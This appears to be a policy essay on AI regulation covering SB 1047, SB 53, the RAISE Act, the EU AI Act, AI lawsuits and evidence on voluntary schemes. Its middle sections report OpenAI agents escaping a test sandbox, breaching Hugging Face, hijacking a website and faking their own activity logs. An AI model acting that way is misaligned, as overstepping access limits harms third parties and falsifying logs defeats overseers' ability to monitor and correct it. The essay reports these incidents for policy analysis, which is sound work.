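Voluntary measures can start quickly. On 12 September, Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators, and they had begun work by November. By contrast, the US EPA took more than five years to write the chemical accident rule that Congress ordered in 1990. If models are improving twice as fast as before, a rule that took that long to write would cover systems no longer in use.

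Developers also know things that officials do not. They can run a test on an unfinished model, watch how its behaviour changes during training and alter the test the next day. In Shavell's analysis, such knowledge is a reason to leave decisions to the companies, but only if they would have to pay for the harm, which is doubtful for the largest AI risks. Letting evaluators work inside companies can spread some of this expertise, much as INPO borrowed experienced staff from the utilities it inspected.

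Voluntary practices can provide a basis for law, as the Asilomar scientists' precautions did for the NIH guidelines. California now requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues find that rules in New York and the European Union use the same idea. Legislators could see which parts of the companies' voluntary frameworks were workable before writing them into law. The offshore oil industry's voluntary standard served the same purpose before regulators made it a rule in 2010.

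A practice that most companies follow can gain legal weight even if no statute requires it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns developers that the June review scheme could become a standard of care. A court might then find a company negligent for releasing a dangerous model without a review. That would give developers outside the scheme a financial reason to join, although the scheme's secrecy would make it hard for a judge to decide what a careful company should have done.

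Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs. The proposals do not depend on that optimism, and someone more worried about AI could support all five and want them sooner.

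A voluntary measure can become a reason to delay the law it was meant to prepare for, as the oil industry's standard did before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last only until regulation replaced them. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law, and the 2026 accord again promises outside scrutiny of the most powerful models. An expiry date would make further delay harder, because the companies and the government would have to show what the audits had found before renewing the arrangement.

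## AI laws, lawsuits and votes

Unlike Congress, three American states and the European Union have passed binding rules for the most capable models. California's was the first state law to take effect, in January 2026. It followed a stronger bill that the governor vetoed.

### The bill California vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan detailed enough for an outsider to check. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties,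 at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by AI, or something comparably grave.

Two provisions dealt with familiar weaknesses of liability. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that their models' actions could be traced back to them, because victims need to know whom to sue. Courts could also have disregarded a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid paying damages.

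Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Eight members of Congress from California had written to him that the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

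### What SB 53 requires instead

Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

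SB 53 leaves each company to choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Several developers had already weakened theirs. The 2010 offshore drilling rule similarly let operators decide which risks were acceptable. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

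Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

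SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing to train a model and then broke the law in a way that damaged someone's property, SB 1047 would have let the state seek up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its main duties.

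### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

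| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Large frontier developers, much as in California |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
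| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

Accounts of New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives $3 million, while the firm's later *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives $1 million per violation.

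New York's financial regulator can write detailed rules under the RAISE Act, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. That should make the law easier to keep up to date. In California, a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let officials revise its computing threshold every year.

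The first compulsory AI audits in the United States will begin two years later than they would have if SB 1047 had not been vetoed. A former OpenAI employee similarly told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

### The first test of SB 53

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

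The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by tampering with a model's weights or by losing control of the model. The third requires harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

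KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the exclusion applies is arguable, because the law excludes deception only during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of a METR investigation. A prosecutor could call that reportable deception, but would still have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

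Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, since the bill counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls as safety incidents. But it too required an incident to increase the risk of critical harm "demonstrably", so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the breach qualified.

A reporting duty would have made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI made public within days of learning of it. It might have mattered more in May, when OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report in September. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking. If the company had known at the time and had to tell the state within 72 hours, officials would have had about two months' warning before the larger attack on Hugging Face, though they might not have acted on it.

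Compulsory audits could also have gone further than the investigation OpenAI allowed. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, agreed to examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. SB 1047 would have given auditors access to unredacted material and required them to assess internal controls. Even so, the first yearly audit might not have been finished by July.

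### Is anyone complying?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged that OpenAI's risk assessments are missing. The group had earlier accused the company, in February 2026, of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model did not need those safeguards.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published an assessment with a new model, but not whether it has sent the state the required summaries of assessments for models it uses only internally, because those summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

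On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but not agents taking over the developer's own systems, which California says has also happened at OpenAI.

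*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents SB 53 as a way to avoid choosing between acting too early and acting too late. Companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, the government checks, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The report says California still needs better independent evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of its contributors have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI.

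This design is sensible because delay is worth much more when someone uses the time to learn. But the law has to produce the evidence, and in the law's first year the public learned most about loss of control from companies' voluntary disclosures, journalists and the attorney general's investigation.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, asking a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

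The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two older statutes cited on its title page: the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the civil code that lets officials act against public nuisances. The title page does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still enter the case because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over practices that break other laws.

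Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The complaint says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune, though the two counts may use different definitions. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

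OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and says it has cooperated with Bonta's office. None of the allegations has yet gone to trial.

The older laws may give the state more power than the one written for AI. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court might count each misled customer as a separate violation, so penalties for misleading 40,000 customers could reach $100 million. A nuisance claim also lets a judge order precautions before a catastrophe, so it does not depend on the company's ability to pay for the damage.

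However, such a case can take many years. Local governments in California brought a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

### Why Congress has not acted

Members of Congress have spent much of their effort on AI debating whether to stop states from regulating it. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have restricted enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would need to persuade a court or pressure the states in some other way.

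The dispute makes compromise difficult. Many companies and Republicans want a federal law mainly because it could override state laws. Supporters of the state laws would accept that only if the federal rules were at least as strong. Either side can block a bill it considers worse than the status quo.

Bipartisan talks stalled, and in September 2026 objections blocked AI bills in Congress. Trump's opposition made passing them even harder, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

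Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna said federal regulation would be better. He may be right, but two years after the veto there is no comprehensive federal AI law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would criminalize some of today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

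### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, more than five years after its proposal.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Many have signed a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

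The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. In December 2026 these powers were four months old, too new to judge by results.

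In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone other parts of the act, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Rules on high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI built into products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The delay did not apply to the systemic-risk duties.

It is also unclear how well the European rules would deal with a breach like the one in July. The duties apply to companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, and lawyers could argue over how far those duties cover an unreleased experimental model.

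### Lawsuits and insurance

On 12 November, four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than damages, so the groups do not have to put a price on a catastrophe that has not happened. They must still convince a judge that they are entitled to sue.

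Other cases concern harm to individual users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT, alleging negligence, a defective product and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Cases like this may make developers more careful with children and other vulnerable users, but they give developers much less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay.

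From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will treat software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defective system will not need to prove that its maker was negligent. The directive mainly covers harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to their property. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability.

Insurers have continued to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

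Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million loss from AI in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $25 million. But if every business uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer will usually pay nothing and occasionally owe $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion loss.

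A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI agents, in some cases only after testing them. Such testing could improve ordinary business uses of AI, much as insurers' inspections do in other industries. But AI developers, unlike American nuclear operators, have no shared pool to cover catastrophic losses.

### What voters want

The American public has favoured AI rules for some time. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Similarly, 55% in the September 2026 poll thought slower development would be good. But supporting rules in a poll requires no sacrifice, and most people choose candidates based on other issues.

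Donors have given large sums to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by technology investors and executives, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

The closest thing to a public vote on AI came in local elections on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents' main concerns were electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news organisation Capital B.

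These results are weak evidence of how voters weigh catastrophic risk. Residents were deciding about burdens they could see and would bear themselves, and local democracy handles such decisions well. A town cannot make a model safer by refusing to host its computers, and the company can usually build elsewhere. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI development might slow, but this would hold back medical research as much as dangerous experiments.

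### The case against early rules

Critics of SB 1047 reasonably argued in 2024 that nobody knew which precautions would work. Some early AI laws have gone badly. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed it before it took effect because companies and the governor considered it unworkable. The EU's delays reflect a similar problem.

That argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against reporting and audits, which help officials find out what works. It also became weaker in July 2026, when a model from one of the large developers that SB 1047 targeted breached outside computers on its own, a danger that opponents had called hypothetical. Newsom's warning about smaller models may still prove correct, since computing thresholds miss dangerous systems that take little computing power to train.

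The direct costs of the state laws seem modest. If audits, lawyers and extra staff cost a developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, and the largest developers would spend a much smaller share. A rule that delayed new models would cause much larger losses, in sales and in benefits to users, but SB 53 requires no waiting period or licence.

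Companies also object to following different rules in different states. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. DWT's description fits the laws better so far. They differ on deadlines and audits, but a company can generally comply with all three by meeting the strictest requirement. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could afford to avoid them. Conflicts could arise if one state required something that another prohibited.

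Some argue that state rules create "regulatory chaos" and slow American innovation in the competition with China, Space War reports. Laws that require documents and audits are unlikely to reduce the United States' lead by much, but a law that limited the speed of development could, unless China accepted a similar limit. Since 2023, China has itself required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment, though those rules are largely about political content.

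### Can legislatures keep up?

The sponsors of the state laws admitted that AI progress might outrun the government's ability to respond. Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, had spent years writing binding rules, but on 3 September they joined other lawmakers in calling on frontier companies to slow down voluntarily, Mission Local reports.

California lawmakers are already revisiting SB 53. In October they questioned AI executives and called for broader safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to strengthen the law. SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and possibly let officials cap the pace of progress.

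In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27, though he says he would have rejected such a bill a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could be driving its own improvement within a year. Even if he is right about the danger, the bill may come too late. SB 53 took almost a year from its introduction to its start date, and an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The legislature can make an urgent law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

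## What larger samples of programmes and warnings show

Famous disasters make warnings look more reliable than they are. After Bhopal, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, investigators went back through the records and found warnings that people had ignored, but nobody holds an inquiry into a warning that came to nothing. If experts give 100 warnings and ten prove right, someone who studies only the ten disasters will find a good warning before each of them and miss the other 90.

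Studies of many cases can reduce this problem, but they depend on who chose the cases and how.

### Scoring 161 voluntary schemes

In 2010 the British government decided to regulate only as a last resort. *Using regulation as a last resort?*, a 2015 report by the bird conservation charity RSPB, examined whether voluntary schemes were a good substitute for regulation. The researchers searched the web for terms such as "voluntary agreement" and found enough information to score 161 schemes, mostly in Europe. About two-thirds dealt with environmental matters such as waste and energy use, and the rest with subjects such as advertising and workplace safety.

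| Question | What earned a low score | Schemes with enough data | Share of those scoring low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the scheme meet its targets? | Meeting half of them or fewer | 91% | 64% |
| Were the targets ambitious? | Asking for no more than firms would have done anyway, or too little to solve the problem | 30% | 78% |
| Did enough firms join? | Half of them or fewer | 52% | 57% |

A scheme needs an ambitious target, wide participation and high compliance. In the RSPB's example, a scheme aims to cut pollution by 20%, half the industry joins, and four-fifths of the members meet the target, so the industry's pollution falls by only 8%.

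Overall, 82% of the schemes scored low on at least one of the three questions. The true share may be higher, because most schemes lacked data on one or two questions. Only one of the roughly 26 schemes with data on all three avoided a low score.

The RSPB campaigns for stronger environmental law, so it had an interest in this result, though three academics reviewed a draft. A web search may turn up controversial schemes more easily than quiet successes, but the RSPB also sometimes relied on companies' own figures, which would make schemes look better. The biggest gap is that the RSPB did not score any binding rules in the same way, and governments miss their targets too.

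Schemes did better when a government backed them with related rules or financial incentives, or credibly threatened to regulate. About 34% of these schemes avoided a low score, compared with 8% of the others. This fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which firms act to prevent a law from being passed. However, the others include schemes for which the RSPB found no information about government pressure.

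### Do other reviews agree?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) that most schemes had met their targets. However, it found few cases in which a scheme had improved the environment much beyond what would have happened anyway. The two reviews disagree about how often schemes miss their targets, but both suggest that many targets were too easy.

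Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese were more positive in a 2009 review, concluding that voluntary programmes may achieve "small environmental improvements at relatively low cost" (quoted in Carrigan and Harrington, 2015, *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*). This is a reasonable case for using such programmes on modest problems.

Even a scheme that meets its target may have achieved little. In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to half the 1988 level by 1995. Releases fell by 55%. But some of that fall came before the programme began, the Montreal Protocol was already ending the use of two of the chemicals, and only 13% of eligible firms joined. Carrigan and Harrington report that estimates of the programme's own effect range from almost nothing to a 45% reduction.

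A more recent British study, published by Anthony Laverty and colleagues in 2019, compared two voluntary schemes. From 2003 to 2010 a government agency set targets for salt in food and closely monitored companies' progress. In 2011 a new government replaced this with looser pledges, called the Public Health Responsibility Deal. The study estimated that men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year before the change and by only 0.11 grams a year after it. It attributed about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke to the slowdown. Companies may have made the easiest cuts first, so some slowdown was likely under any policy.

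Voluntary schemes can also be slow and expensive to set up. Denmark spent two and a half years negotiating one on transport packaging, and 31 British civil servants worked on a set of 42 climate agreements, according to the RSPB.

The RSPB advises against relying on voluntary schemes where a risk is serious, irreversible or poorly understood. That seems sensible, but its sample barely tests the advice, because few of the schemes dealt with risks that could cause a catastrophe. Fear of a shared disaster can make an industry try harder, as it did with American nuclear operators.

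### Leaded petrol and other late lessons

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published 14 case studies of hazards, such as asbestos, on which governments had acted late or not at all. Its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added more cases and presents the project as an illustration of how damaging it can be to neglect precaution. The editors therefore mostly chose warnings that had proved right. Their cases help explain how governments come to ignore good warnings, but they can't show how common good warnings are.

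Leaded petrol is one of the clearest examples. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its engines from "knocking", which is caused by fuel igniting too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley, who later helped develop CFCs, found that tetraethyl lead solved the problem. In 1922 another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would build up along busy roads. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

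In 1924 several workers making the lead additive for petrol hallucinated and died. New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, called a conference. Yandell Henderson of Yale predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee investigated.

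The committee had seven months and studied 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the research on the compound.

Much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the industry funded. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the compound, and later in Mexican farmers, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that these levels were not natural. He and his colleagues compared modern samples with ancient ones and estimated that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

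The EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in December 1973, 48 years after the conference. The industry sued and lost on appeal in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average person's blood lead fell by 37%. Other countries followed over several decades, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Regulation of exhaust pollutants other than lead helped. A 1970 clean air law required carmakers to cut them, and carmakers chose to do so with catalytic converters. Lead ruins converters, so General Motors, which had promoted leaded petrol in the 1920s, now needed unleaded fuel.

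The delay did great harm. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. The figure is uncertain for older people because national surveys of blood lead began only in 1976.

Acting in 1925 would also have cost something, but probably much less. Ethanol also prevents knocking, and about two dozen countries were already blending it or similar additives into petrol. In the 1930s an American ethanol blend sold for the same price as leaded petrol but cost dealers about a penny more to handle, which cut their profits. The plant that made it had closed by 1939, and competition did not correct the mistake. The Federal Trade Commission made things worse in 1936 by ordering competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it declared entirely safe for the public.

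### 88 alleged false alarms

For the first *Late lessons* volume, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but found none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the Y2K bug as a possible case. Before January 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to repair software that could not handle the new date. Very little then failed, but it is hard to tell whether this was because the danger had been small or because the repairs had worked.

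Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, made a more thorough search. They combed the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They then accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions:

- a government had taken action to reduce the suspected risk;
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67–95%, that the risk did not exist.

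| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism in meat |
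| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, a sweetener |

Of the four cases, only saccharin and food irradiation involved restrictions on a product or technology. Saccharin carried an American cancer warning from 1977 because it caused tumours in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people. American regulators withdrew an approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation for years, though later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The other two cases were a vaccination campaign against swine flu and the government's encouragement of farmers to plant extra maize in 1971, when it expected a crop disease to return in force.

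Four out of 88 is surprisingly few, since the critics who compiled these lists were looking for overreactions. But a few books supplied most of the cases, and some cases, such as air pollution, were weak candidates. The lists may also miss the worst mistakes, because nobody may ever know what was lost when a rule stops a company from developing a useful product.

The result depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If all proved to be real risks, false alarms would make up 6% of the 64 cases in which the danger was real, unsettled or false. If half proved harmless, the share would be 31%, and if all did, 56%. These figures assume that governments acted in every unsettled case. Later evidence has been mixed. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, but in 2023 the UN's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical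 long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans.

The definition also leaves out most of what people mean by over-regulation. It excludes a rule against a real but tiny risk, however much the rule costs, and a rule that does more harm than good by creating another danger, as closing nuclear reactors probably did in Germany. Hansen and Tickner's study shows only that governments seldom acted against risks that scientists later confidently ruled out, which is not enough to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

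The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, made a similar objection in an article for the Cambridge Network, saying that the definition was too narrow and the verdict on genetically modified crops indefensible. It also complained that the study treated the safety of the MMR vaccine as unsettled. But Hansen and Tickner said that reviews had found no link with autism, and they excluded the case because governments kept recommending the vaccine. Their count therefore omits real harm, because frightened parents refused the vaccine even though no rule required it.

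### When a false alarm is worth it

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but no pandemic occurred. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the campaign. Compensation and legal costs later added roughly $100 million.

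Ford's decision looks better when judged by what he knew. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. Ignoring side effects, and assuming vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 4%. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, but storing the vaccine would have avoided nearly all the harm from vaccination.

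A good policy can produce many false alarms. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent a $20 billion loss is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. If the chance is 10%, the precaution will be unnecessary nine times out of ten but still save money on average. Very few false alarms may therefore mean that governments wait for too much evidence. Hansen and Tickner suggest this as one explanation for their result, along with industry campaigns to portray real risks as scares.

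### Why voters pay for relief more readily than prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compares federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent more on preparedness, which gives governments a reason to wait for a disaster before spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, however, the government spent around $195 million a year on preparedness and $3 billion a year on relief.

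The $15 figure may be too high. A 2005 study for the US disaster agency found that its grants for reducing damage saved about $4 for every dollar spent, which is still a very good return. Preparedness budgets were also so small that any reward from voters would have been hard to detect. And voters may never have heard about a new drainage channel, while they would probably notice a relief cheque.

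These disasters were mostly storms and floods, which happen often enough for people to learn from them. Voters would probably give even less credit for preventing a disaster that nobody has experienced. Governments can partly avoid this problem by making preparation a permanent duty that does not depend on each year's budget.

### What rules cost

The British government has estimated that the measurable benefits of its environmental rules are about three times their cost, according to the RSPB. That is an average, so some of the rules could still be very poor. Departments also have a reason to present their own work favourably.

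But governments sometimes overestimate costs. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later results for 28 rules, mostly American, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. Some of the savings came from new technology, but some rules cost less only because fewer firms complied or pollution fell by less than expected.

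Life-saving programmes vary enormously in value for money. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues gathered cost estimates for about 500 ways of saving lives in the US. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. These figures suggest that moving money between programmes could save many lives. However, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the most expensive environmental measures in the sample had never taken effect. The estimates also left out benefits such as healthier wildlife.

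Rules can also lose their effect. Some American states required factories to draw up plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry them out. According to Carrigan and Harrington, Lori Bennear found that releases were about 30% lower in these states than in others, but the difference disappeared after six years.

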